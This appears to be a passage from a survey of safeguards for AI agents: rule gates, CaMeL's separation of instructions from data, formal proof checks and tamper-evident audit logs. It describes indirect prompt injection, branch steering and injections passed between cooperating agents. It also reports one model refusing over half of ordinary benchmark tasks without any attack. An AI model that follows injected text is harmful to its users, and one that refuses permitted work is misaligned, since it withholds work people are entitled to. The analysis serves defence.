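*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) proposes a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In the paper's example, the trigger is a money transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the sender's family, and the enforcement is to ask the user for confirmation. A rule can also stop the agent, run a predefined action or ask the model to reconsider. This last option loses much of the benefit of fixed rules, because the outcome depends on the model again.

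The researchers tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. The first wrote and ran code in response to 750 risky instructions of 25 types. It tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. The rules flagged nothing in two categories, but inspection showed that the 58 programs there didn't contain the intended fault. Without those programs, the rules caught 91%. The researchers examined the flagged programs and let about one in six through as harmless, so a gate like this would also create work for reviewers.

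With fixed rules, a household-robot agent carried out no dangerous instructions in any of the ten categories, compared with as many as 79% in a single category without the rules. The share of safe tasks it completed fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. A self-driving agent obeyed the traffic rules in every test scenario.

Wang and colleagues wrote these rules from descriptions of the risks in the same test sets, so the results mainly show that the language can express the rules. Another test is a better guide to new risks. In it, OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules after seeing a tenth of the code and household scenarios. In the remaining scenarios, its rules caught 87% of the risky code and 71% of the household hazards. Its rules also kept the self-driving agent within the law in five of eight scenarios.

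Cedar, a language that Amazon developed for access control, allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule matches and no "forbid" rule does. AgentSpec, by contrast, lets through any action that no rule covers. If someone gives the refund agent a new tool for issuing gift cards, AgentSpec won't restrict it until somebody writes a rule, while Cedar will block it until somebody writes a "permit" rule. Cedar's default seems better for actions that move money, because a missing rule then causes complaints instead of losses. Cedar can only allow or deny a request, though, so the shop would have to build the handover to staff separately, perhaps by making staff approval one of the facts that a "permit" rule checks.

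Both languages enforce a policy as written, which may differ from what its author meant. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music app that lets a band's members download the band's unreleased album. A rule that checks only whether the user's role is "band member" would let members of any band download it. When a language model wrote Cedar policies directly from prose, 132 of 200 matched the reference policy. Adding reviewed requirements and a formal checker raised this to 178.

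People also struggle to read such rules. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2026) reports a user study of cloud access policies in which reviewers judged the hardest policy changes correctly 39% of the time. With a readable summary of what each policy allowed, they were correct 93% of the time. The shop's refunds manager should therefore be able to read a plain-language summary of what the gate allows, as well as the code.

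### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent will read, and the model may follow them as if they came from its user. A gate catches the resulting action only if that action breaks a rule. CaMeL, introduced in 2025, is instead designed to prevent the hidden text from changing the agent's plan at all.

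*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL uses two models. A planning model receives only the user's instruction and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program that fixes which tools to call and under what conditions. A second model extracts information from the untrusted text but can't use tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and can apply security rules before every tool call.

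For the refund agent, the shop's standing instructions would be the trusted part and the customer's message would be data. The program might extract the order number and the reason for the return, look up the order, pay a refund if the item arrived damaged within the last 30 days, and otherwise pass the request to staff. A command hidden in the message couldn't add a step to this program. But a customer could still lie about the damage to send the program down the branch that pays the refund. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, and CaMeL permits it.

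*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable number of tasks. Later tests found a larger drop in task completion. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks and on a version of AgentDojo with 97 ordinary tasks. In both, a coordinating agent delegated work to specialised agents. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there were no attacks.

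| Model | Maintenance tasks, without and with CaMeL | AgentDojo tasks, without and with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% → 82.1% | 86.6% → 73.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% → 67.0% | 91.1% → 84.4% (45 tasks only) |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% → 64.3% | 78.4% → 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% → 55.4% | 76.3% → 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% → 20.5% | 27.8% → 13.4% |

Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks even without an attack, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. Its AgentDojo figures therefore cover only the other 45. Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that more capable models tend to cope better with the restrictions. But the trend is uneven, since Fable 5 had the highest score on the maintenance tasks without protection and still lost 21 points with it. That is a reason to measure the loss for each model and task.

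Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner has to write the program before it has any data. If an ordinary agent finds that an order arrived in two parcels, it can look up the second one, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already has a branch for that case. The researchers also had to document the format of every tool's output, because the planner has no example to work from.

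CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, with 949 attacked cases per model. The rate for GPT-4.1 fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, but no attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. On this benchmark, CaMeL therefore lowered GPT-5.5's ordinary performance by 13 points with no measured gain in security. GPT-5.5 could still be vulnerable without protection, because the attacks were fixed in advance and a real attacker would adapt. The tests ran with no security rules switched on, so they measured only the effect of separating the plan from the data.

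All the remaining successful attacks exploited the handover between agents. A coordinating agent put text from a web page into its message to a second agent, which treated the whole message as trusted instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that a hierarchy of two or more such agents can't guarantee a protected plan if any tool returns untrusted data. Their remedy sends data between agents through a separate channel, and no attack in the benchmark succeeded against it. It reduced the completion rate for maintenance tasks by another 3.2 percentage points on average. Even this version inherits a flaw in CaMeL's interpreter, which can label a value as trusted when untrusted data has influenced it indirectly. A vendor who combines several protected agents therefore can't assume that the security claim made for each agent holds for the whole system.

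CaMeL also uses more tokens. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens on the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports an increase from about 13,000 to 456,000 output tokens over 17 tasks. The protected agents could attempt each task five times, which may explain part of the increase.

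### Aegis and its 48 blocked attacks

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a general-purpose gate of the same name that developers can add to an existing agent with little new code. The gate extracts all the text in a proposed tool call, including deeply nested text, and compares it with 22 patterns typical of attacks. It then applies the organisation's own rules and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. While a call is on hold, the agent can't do anything else.

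Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a set that its developers compiled. It raised false alarms on 6 of 500 harmless calls and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. In their paper, Nian and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that gates are practical, while acknowledging that one such layer doesn't solve agent safety. Two of Aegis's developers co-wrote the paper, so it doesn't provide independent confirmation.

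The 48 attacks came from published lists and benchmarks, and nearly all belong to categories that the 22 patterns were written to detect. The result is good evidence that Aegis works as designed against known kinds of attack, but it doesn't show what share of real attacks Aegis would stop. Even if the 48 were a random sample of real attacks, a perfect score would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 6% at 95% confidence, and real attackers look for whatever the patterns miss. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that Aegis may miss new variants and can't stop calls that bypass it. The set also doesn't test mistakes that happen without an attack, which probably cause most of a refund agent's failures.

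A false-alarm rate of 1.2% would mean about 240 false alarms a day for the refund agent, which makes about 20,000 calls a day if each step is one call. If the false alarms were spread at random, about 21% of requests would have at least one. In the test, though, all six false alarms came from legitimate database queries that used an "or" condition, so the shop might see far fewer, or could relax that pattern for the queries it uses. Speed is unlikely to be a problem, since 20 checks would add about 0.17 seconds to a request. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* reports less than a millisecond per call for typical sets of rules in its own tests.

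Larger test sets have since appeared, but developers still tend to compile their own. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes a gate with 170 rules that classified 95.0% of 300 scenarios correctly. Adding four optional rules for compatibility with the benchmark raised this to 97.0%, which shows how easily developers can improve a score on a test they control. *Parallax* (2026) is more informative because it reports the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. In its default setting, the system blocked 277 of 280 attacks and none of 50 legitimate actions. In its strictest setting, it blocked all 280 attacks but also 36% of the legitimate actions. Most organizations wouldn't accept that many interruptions to stop three more attacks.

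### What a perfect gate leaves behind

A gate can stop only failures that break a written rule. Suppose 2% of the shop's refund requests fail, or 20 a day, and 40% of those failures break a rule. A perfect gate would stop 8 a day and leave 12, a failure rate of 1.2%. More generally,

failure rate with the gate = f(1 − cd) + (1 − f)b

where f is the failure rate without the gate, c is the share of failures that break a written rule, d is the share of those that the gate catches, and b is the share of good requests that the gate spoils. A perfect gate has d = 1 and b = 0, which gives 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012.

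The calculation assumes that every request the gate stops is handled correctly, by the model on a second attempt or by staff. If the gate also spoiled one good request in 200, the failure rate would rise to about 1.7%, and more than half the benefit would disappear. Even a perfect gate would need rules that cover more than 95% of failures to get from 2% to the shop's target of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000.

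The remaining 12 failures might include a refund for the wrong item in the right order, or a valid claim that the agent refused because it misunderstood the message. Ma and Schmid likewise don't claim that every action their rules allow is what the user wanted. The gate still limits the damage from these failures, since no refund can exceed the price paid.

The shop can estimate c by running its rules on past failures and counting how many they would have stopped. The estimate will be too high if the people who wrote the rules had already seen those failures. The shop could then raise c by turning more of the returns policy into code. This works well for deadlines and amounts, which the gate can look up, but badly for a rule such as "refund items that arrived damaged", because the only evidence may be the customer's message, which the gate would have to rely on the model to interpret.

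## Designs that check answers by formal proof

A refund agent might tell a customer that she can return a sale item when the shop's policy excludes sale items. A policy gate on payments won't stop that message, because sending it doesn't involve the payment system. Some builders therefore check the answer itself by formal verification. They write the rules and the answer in logic, and a program called a solver establishes whether the answer follows from the rules. The solver's proof covers every case, unlike testing, which covers only a sample. But the proof is about the formulas, and someone first has to translate the policy and the answer into them.

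### One refund rule, from prose to verdict

Suppose the returns policy reads: "We refund items within 30 days of delivery. We don't refund sale items unless they arrived damaged." A translation into logic needs four variables: the days since delivery, whether the item was on sale, whether it arrived damaged, and whether the customer is eligible for a refund. The policy then becomes three rules, in which ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not" and ⇒ means "implies":

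(days ≤ 30 ∧ ¬sale) ⇒ eligible

(days ≤ 30 ∧ damaged) ⇒ eligible

(days > 30 ∨ (sale ∧ ¬damaged)) ⇒ ¬eligible

The agent writes, "Your kettle came 12 days ago, so you can have a refund." The premise is days = 12, and the claim is that the customer is eligible. The solver looks for a counterexample, a case where the rules and the premise hold but the claim is false. It finds one, an undamaged kettle bought in a sale, so the claim doesn't follow. The rules don't contradict the claim either, because a full-price kettle would qualify.

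Now suppose the customer also wrote that the kettle arrived damaged. A counterexample would be a customer who has a damaged item on day 12 but isn't eligible. The second rule excludes this case, so no counterexample exists and the solver has proved the claim. If the kettle had arrived 45 days ago, the solver could use the third rule to prove the claim false.

The translation has already settled points that the policy left open. "Within 30 days" may or may not include day 30, and it's unclear whether a damaged sale item also has a 30-day limit. The solver can't detect a wrong choice because it works only on the formulas.

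### How Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks work

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that automates these steps. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a customer uploads a policy document of up to 50,000 characters, and language models extract the variables and rules. The service then produces a report that scores how much of the document the rules cover and how accurately they represent it. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* adds that the report links each rule to the statements in the document that support it, so a refunds manager can review the result without reading formal logic. The shop can also write test questions with known answers before it locks a version for use.

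*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how the service checks the agent's answer to a customer. Three language models separately translate the question and the answer into premises and claims, and the solver checks whether the translations mean the same thing. By default, all three must agree. The solver then tests each claim against the rules, and the service returns one of seven verdicts.

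| Verdict | What it means | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The claim follows from the rules and premises | Damaged kettle, day 12, "you can have a refund" |
| Invalid | The rules and premises contradict the claim | The same answer on day 45 |
| Satisfiable | The claim may be true or false, depending on missing facts | Day 12, with nothing about sale or damage |
| Impossible | The premises conflict with the rules | Damaged sale item, where one rule allows the refund and another forbids it |
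| Translation ambiguous | The models' translations disagree | "It came about a month ago" |
| No translations | The variables can't express the text | A question about gift wrapping |
| Too complex | The input exceeds the service's limits | A very long conversation |

An "impossible" verdict often results from a mistake in the rules. An and colleagues translated Ryanair's refund policy, which begins by refusing refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated. Exceptions appear later, including one for passengers the airline refused to board. The automatic translation turned the general statement and this exception into two conflicting rules. When a chatbot correctly told a passenger who had been refused boarding that a refund was due, the service returned "impossible" and listed both rules.

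A "valid" verdict covers only what the variables can express. AWS gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to ask to submit homework late. If no variable records whether the note is fake, the service may find the request valid, although it will probably list the fake note as untranslated text. Nor does it check the refund customer's claim that the kettle arrived damaged. The service only reports its findings, so the shop has to write the code that holds back an answer.

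### What "up to 99% accuracy" measures

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". AWS also used the same figure in its launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), and in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). None of the three defines the figure or gives the data behind it.

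The closest published figure came three months after the launch, when Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in an earlier version of An and colleagues' paper, reported "soundness" above 99%. The later version defines the term:

soundness = 1 − (wrong answers passed as valid ÷ all answers checked)

The advertised figure probably refers to soundness, though AWS doesn't confirm this. Soundness differs greatly from ordinary accuracy, since a checker that never passed anything would score 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, so they also report the share of correct answers that the service confirms.

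A test of the service used 563 question-and-answer pairs about 59 documents and ran each pair three times, for 1,689 decisions. A third of the answers weren't valid. The service passed 179 answers, of which 10 (5.6%) were wrong. Its soundness, the share of all decisions that didn't pass a wrong answer, was 99.4%. But it passed only 169 of the 1,131 correct answers (14.9%), so its accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%.

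That last figure depends on how many wrong answers go in. Suppose the shop checks 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong. If the checker passes a share a of the wrong answers and a share r of the correct ones, then

share wrong among passed answers = 100a / (100a + 900r)

The first three rows of the table use error rates from An and colleagues' test. The last two are hypothetical.

| Checker | Wrong answers passed | Correct answers passed | Share wrong among those passed | Soundness |
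|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, three translations must agree | 1.8 | 134 | 1.3% | 99.8% |
| Amazon's service, one translation | 4.8 | 252 | 1.9% | 99.5% |
| One language model judging after extended reasoning, no proof | 8.8 | 495 | 1.7% | 99.1% |
| Passes 1.8% of wrong answers and 45% of correct ones | 1.8 | 405 | 0.4% | 99.8% |
| Passes 10% of wrong answers and 15% of correct ones | 10 | 135 | 6.9% | 99.0% |

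All five checkers reach 99% soundness, but an answer that the fifth passes is about sixteen times as likely to be wrong as one that the fourth passes. A buyer therefore needs the checker's two error rates and an estimate of how often the agent's unchecked answers are wrong.

The third row weakens the case for proof. An ordinary model with no solver passed far more wrong answers than Amazon's system, but it also confirmed almost four times as many correct ones, so the share of its passed answers that were wrong was only slightly higher, at 1.7% compared with 1.3%. That gap could be chance, because Amazon's figure rests on only ten wrong approvals, which may have come from as few as four questions. In the shop's case, Amazon's strictest setting would leave about 864 answers a day for revision or for staff. Even if all of those were resolved correctly, the shop would still give 1.8 wrong answers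 in 1,000, which misses its target of fewer than 1.

An and colleagues reply that an unconfirmed answer isn't a failure, since the agent can revise it using the solver's counterexample. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of valid answers from 9% to 46%. Each round also gives a wrong answer another chance to pass, but after up to ten rounds, the service had passed answers to only 1 of 14 questions that the source documents couldn't answer, while a panel of three model judges had passed 9. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, which would be a noticeable delay in a live chat.

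Human review of the rules should also help, because the main test used rules that nobody had corrected. In the Ryanair case, several person-hours of corrections raised the share of correct answers confirmed from 25% to 45.5% and reduced the number of wrong answers passed from two to none. But that test included only 18 wrong answers, so the true rate of passing wrong answers could still be as high as about 15% at 95% confidence. Only about a third of the test questions were kept out of the correction process.

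The measurement is also limited because the researchers made most of the wrong test answers mechanically, for example by deleting a condition or reversing a claim, and they concede that real models may err differently. The test set isn't public, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement exactly, and nobody outside AWS appears to have published a comparable one. In *VERAFI*, Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2026) report 94.7% correct answers on financial questions with rules from the same service, but they work at AWS too. Their result also measures something different, because their system puts the rules in the model's prompt and doesn't prove the answers.

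### Finding mistakes in the translation

The solver's verdict is correct if the formulas are, so errors come from the rules or from the translation of the answer into formulas. AWS tells customers to check the translation first when a test fails unexpectedly. In 2026, researchers published several ways to detect these errors.

One method is to translate the same rule repeatedly and compare the results. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, did this with a system called VERIMED on 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine. A language model translated each requirement five times, and a solver checked whether the versions were equivalent. Twelve requirements produced conflicting versions. One of them set different thresholds for flow rates of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" millilitres a minute, and its translations disagreed at exactly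 200. The solver returned that value as an example, and the model used it to rewrite the requirement. After rewriting, all twelve produced consistent translations.

Consistent translations after rewriting don't prove that the model chose the meaning the engineers intended, so VERIMED shows the new wording to a person. For the returns policy, the same method might reveal that day 30 is unclear, but only the shop can decide whether to refund a return made that day. Like voting, repeated translation misses any misreading that the model makes every time.

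Hall and Eiers also wrote a faulty version of each of the 64 requirements. All the faulty sets were still logically consistent, including one that required the machine to do the opposite of what was safe when the dialysis fluid got too cold. Checking only for contradictions would therefore have missed every fault. VERIMED detected 63 of them by comparing the faulty formulas with the originals. This comparison can catch later changes but not an error in the first translation.

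A model's "verified accuracy" on 65 questions about what the machine must do was 98.5% with feedback containing a specific counterexample, and 55.4% without feedback. The solver determined which answers counted as correct by checking them against the translated requirements, so the experiment shows that counterexamples help a model conform to the formulas. An answer that conformed to a wrong formula would also count as correct.

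Another method is to translate a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, then have a solver check whether the two formal versions are equivalent. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tested this on Texas traffic and wildlife rules. Depending on the model and the body of law, the two versions were equivalent on the first attempt for only 44.7% to 67.1% of the rules. The rules that were hard to repair often contained exceptions, nested conditions or limits that depended on another value, all of which are common in returns policies.

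Passing this check is useful but fairly weak evidence. A separate language model compared the original English with the back-translation and flagged a change in meaning in about 16% of the rules that passed and 29% of those that failed. Amrollahi and colleagues note that this comparison is noisy. The round trip also misses some errors. If the first translation drops the words "unless they arrived damaged", the English version made from it won't contain them, and the second translation will match the first.

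*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) changes how a builder chooses between conflicting translations. Acar and Goldweber work at AWS and tested the method on rules for configuring cloud services. One rule required logging on all of a service's "methods", the kinds of request it accepts. Of ten translations, four would approve a service with no methods, three would require at least one, and the other three fell into smaller groups. A vote would therefore choose the lenient version, although AWS treats a service with no methods as a violation.

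Acar and Goldweber's method uses a solver to order the candidate formulas from strict to lenient. Starting with the strictest, the method queries a language model several times on whether the extra cases that the next formula would allow still comply with the original sentence. It moves to that formula only if most of the replies are yes. A wrong no can leave the builder with a stricter rule than necessary, but only a wrong yes can let a violation through. Acar and Goldweber proved that the result is safe as long as the model never gives a wrong yes, and they checked the proof by computer.

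In the main test, 20 of the 64 rules had conflicting translations. The method chose a safe formula for all 20, while a vote chose an unsafe one in 5 cases. When the same model judged each formula separately, it also chose an unsafe one in 5 cases and rejected every candidate in 6 more, so the step-by-step comparison seems to matter. The researchers found 3 unsafe choices on a further 152 rules, but they inspected only the cases that a language model had flagged, so there may have been more. The method also can't correct a misreading that all the candidates share.

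This meaning of "safe" suits cloud security better than refunds. Rejecting a harmless server configuration wastes some of an engineer's time, but the shop's specification counts refusing a valid refund as a failure. If the shop read its returns policy strictly, it would protect its money but break its promise to customers. It would have to use the strict formula to approve refunds automatically and send disputed cases to staff.

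A correct translation can still leave the customer with a false belief. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, argue that people regularly infer more from a statement than logic supports. Suppose the agent tells someone with a full-price kettle on day 12, "You can return it if it arrived damaged." This follows from the rules, so the solver would pass it. But the customer will probably conclude, wrongly, that an undamaged kettle can't be returned. Chan and colleagues suggest having a language model check the solver's output for such misunderstandings, since models tend to make the same inferences as people. That seems sensible for customer messages, but the final judgement then depends again on a model that can err.

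### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes using formal proof to give quantitative guarantees about what an AI system will do in the world, a more ambitious use than checking an answer against a returns policy. In this proposal, a world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof that a violation can't happen or an upper limit on its probability.

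For a warehouse robot that must never hit a person at speed, the world model would have to include the robot's brakes, its sensors and the ways people move. Nobody can predict where a worker will step, but the designers could assume that a worker may move in any direction at up to, say, 3 metres a second. If the verifier proves that the robot can always stop in time under that assumption, the proof covers every path a worker might take within the speed limit. The proof no longer applies if someone runs faster or a sensor fails in a way the model leaves out.

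The main objection is that most of the world is harder to model than this. Neha Rungta, who works on automated reasoning at AWS, described the general difficulty in AIwire's *Amazon Taps Automated Reasoning to Safeguard Critical AI Systems* (2024): "You don't have the rules of the entire world." A specification such as "cause no serious harm" would require a model of medicine, markets and human behaviour, and the proof would not cover any important effect that the model left out.

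*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* anticipates part of this objection. The world model need not be complete, and how much detail it needs depends on the specification and the setting. It should cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, include too many possibilities rather than too few. Designers can represent their uncertainty by using several world models or a probability distribution over them.

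This is a good answer for the warehouse robot, where physics limits what can happen next, but it is less convincing for an agent that sends emails or gives advice. A cautious model would have to allow for almost any human reaction, so the verifier could prove hardly any action safe. A narrower model would make proofs possible, but someone would have to decide which reactions to leave out. A probability limit also depends on which models are chosen, and it can be badly wrong if none of them resembles reality.

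The specification and the verifier also pose problems. Acar and Goldweber list four different formulas that a model might produce for the sentence "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated", and "harm" is far less precise than "authenticated". Their solver also failed to determine whether any ambiguity remained in 7 of the 20 disputed cases, even though these concerned only cloud service configuration.

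For now, proof is therefore most practical for problems whose boundaries people have already defined. An and colleagues describe Amazon's service as the first from a major cloud provider to build automated reasoning into a safeguard for generative AI, and its world model covers only a policy document. To check a world model of anything larger, an auditor would have to compare its predictions with what actually happens, which takes measurement as well as proof.

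## Records that an outsider can check

Suppose a customer complains in June about a refund that the agent refused in March. The shop needs a record made in March, because a proof about the returns policy won't show what the agent did that day. An outsider who checks the record also needs a reason to believe that nobody has changed it since.

### What an auditor needs from the log

Nian and colleagues argue that an auditor needs all five dimensions of auditability to reach a defensible verdict. The refund agent's log could fall short on any of them.

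| Dimension | Auditor's question | How the refund log could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | What happened? | It lists a call to the payment system but not the amount |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It shows a $40 refund but not the $400 attempt that the gate blocked first |
| Checkable policy | Did the action follow the rules? | It marks a $260 refund "approved" but doesn't name the approver |
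| Attributable responsibility | Who or what was responsible? | It names the agent that paid but not the agent that gave it the task |
| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | It is an ordinary database table that any administrator can edit |

A log could list every payment call an agent made and still lack the details an auditor needs to reconstruct any refund. Nian and colleagues therefore measure separately how many actions appear in the log and how many of the necessary fields are preserved for each one. They also suggest marking the start and end of each phase of the work, because otherwise an auditor can't tell whether a missing approval never happened or wasn't recorded.

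Responsibility is hard to trace when several agents share an access key. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, cite a figure of 45.6% for the share of organisations that run agents this way. If the shop's refund agent and its stock agent share a key, the payment system's records won't show which one acted. Otsuka and colleagues also found no production-ready standard for tracing a task back to a person after it has passed from one agent to a second and then to a third.

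It's hard to know how common these gaps are. Nian and colleagues ran their own scanner on six well-known open-source agent projects and got 617 security warnings, 64% of them about tools that accept unchecked input from a model. They treat this as indirect evidence of the gaps, since a tool with unchecked input is unlikely to leave trustworthy records. But the warnings aren't confirmed faults, and a later version of the scanner classed 615 of its 680 warnings about OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, as probable false alarms. Nian and colleagues also say they haven't yet taken a deployed system through a complete audit.

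### How one missing field defeats a rule

The shop requires a member of staff to approve refunds of more than $200. Suppose the log records the time, order number, amount and status of every refund, but not who approved it. An auditor finds a $260 refund with the status "approved". A member of staff may have approved it, or the agent may have set the status itself. A check against the rule can have the result "complied", "violated" or "undecidable", and the result for this refund is "undecidable".

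Nian and colleagues state the general result that a log can't show whether a rule was followed if a field needed to check the rule is missing from every relevant entry. Adding more entries without that field doesn't help, so if refunds are logged without an approver, ten years of them are no better than one day for checking a rule that depends on the approver. If two of the shop's ten rules depend on the approver, an auditor can check at most 80% of the rules from this log, however long it gets.

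The shop can find such gaps before launch by listing the fields each rule needs and comparing them with the log's format. The missing name affects only large refunds, because the approval rule doesn't apply to a $40 refund. However, an auditor is most likely to ask about the large ones.

### A chain of three refunds

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short code. In a hash chain, the code for each entry depends on the entry's contents and on the code before it, so each code depends on the whole log up to that point. A toy version can use ordinary arithmetic:

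new code = remainder when (37 × previous code + 101 × refund in dollars) is divided by 997

The chain starts from zero. Suppose the agent pays refunds of $40, $250 and $180, and an employee who wrongly approved the $250 refund later changes the recorded amount to $25.

| Entry | Original refund | Original code | Refund after the edit | Code that would now fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | 52 | $40 | 52 |
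| 2 | $250 | 255 | $25 | 461 |
| 3 | $180 | 696 | $180 | 342 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain gets 461 for the second entry but finds 255 in the log, which reveals the edit. If the employee also replaces 255 with 461, the third code no longer matches. To make the log consistent again, the employee has to recompute every later code, which changes the last one from 696 to 342. Anyone who wrote down 696 beforehand can still tell that the log was changed.

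The toy function is too weak for real use because a refund of $1,247 would also give the second entry a code of 255. Real systems compute the code from the whole entry, including the time, the order number and the approver, and they use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same code.

A plain hash chain can miss a change to the last entry in a log, because no later hash depends on that entry. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. The chain revealed the change at every position except the last.

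Digital signatures make a rewrite harder. The recording software signs each code with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An employee who edits the database without having the private key can recompute the codes but can't sign them. Nian and colleagues put signed records at the top of a four-level scale, above hash chains, append-only logs and logs with no protection. The Aegis gate produces signed records as it checks each action. But the shop usually holds the private key, so it could rewrite its whole log and sign the new version.

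### Merkle trees and outside anchors

The shop also needs to show an outsider one entry without handing over every other customer's data, which a Merkle tree makes possible. With four refunds, A to D, the software computes a hash for each. It then hashes the A and B hashes together, does the same for C and D, and hashes those two results to get the root. To show that C is in the log, the shop provides C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The auditor recomputes the root from these and compares the result with the root already on file.

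Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to this proof. For the refund agent's 20,000 daily entries, the proof would need 15 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 480 bytes.

The comparison is useful only if the auditor got the root from somewhere the shop can't change it. Depositing the root with an outsider is called anchoring. Without anchoring, the shop could keep two internally consistent logs and show one to its auditor and the other to its bank. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, neither the chain nor the Merkle tree revealed this kind of fork, but comparing the roots with an outside anchor revealed it every time.

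Bindschaedler and colleagues put their anchors on a public blockchain, which no single company controls. They argue that, of the options they compared, only this one works when two parties haven't agreed in advance on whom to trust. They concede that a transparency log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler for parties who have. The shop can choose its auditor in advance, so sending the auditor a root every hour would probably be enough. A blockchain makes more sense when two companies' agents deal with each other and a dispute could arise.

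An anchor contains no customer data, so if the shop loses the underlying record, the anchor can't restore it and shows only that it existed. Agent Flight Recorder encrypts the content of each entry with a separate key, so the shop can show an auditor three entries without revealing the rest. Destroying the keys makes the content unreadable but leaves the chain intact. This eases the conflict between privacy and long-lasting records, though Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that it satisfies data protection law everywhere.

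### What Agent Flight Recorder and PunkGo cost

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured their system mainly on simulated agent activity. Recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for plain logging, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. One event in a hundred took about 30 milliseconds because the software then closed a batch and signed an anchor for it. For the refund agent, recording would take about seven seconds of computing and 10 megabytes of storage a day.

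Based on measured computing work and assumed prices, anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost a projected $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The shop would pay about 46 cents a day on the cheaper network, or $1,377 on Ethereum. If its requests were spread evenly over the day, it would fill a batch about every seven minutes. Until a batch is anchored, an intruder could rewrite its entries without contradicting an anchor, so smaller batches are safer but more expensive.

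*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a system meant for agents on a person's own computer. Agents submit their actions to a small trusted program, the kernel, which checks their permissions and adds each permitted action to a Merkle tree. The median time per action was 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds, and the kernel handled about 400 actions a second. When Zhang changed the third of five entries directly in the database, the altered entry failed its check against the tree's original root.

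At that speed, the refund agent's daily actions would take less than a minute. The log's growth is a bigger problem, because the prototype loads every stored hash whenever it adds an entry. Zhang abandoned a test with 100,000 entries, a size the shop would reach in five days, because filling the log took too long. Zhang thinks loading only the hashes that each proof needs could fix this.

PunkGo also doesn't log the actions it rejects, unless someone extends it to. An auditor would see the $40 refund but not the $400 attempt before it. Zhang reasons that each agent's limited action budget discourages repeated probing. That may protect the computer, but it leaves a gap in lifecycle coverage, and the shop would want those rejections to find out how often its agent errs. Someone with full administrator rights could also stop the kernel and rebuild the whole tree, and PunkGo doesn't defend against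 this.

### Why an unaltered log may still be wrong

If the agent pays $250 and the software records $25, the chain will protect the wrong figure as well as it would have protected the right one. Zhang states that PunkGo records what an agent reports and doesn't verify what happened in the outside world. Nian and colleagues point out that a signature covers only the period after signing, so signing the log later can't show that nobody edited the entries earlier.

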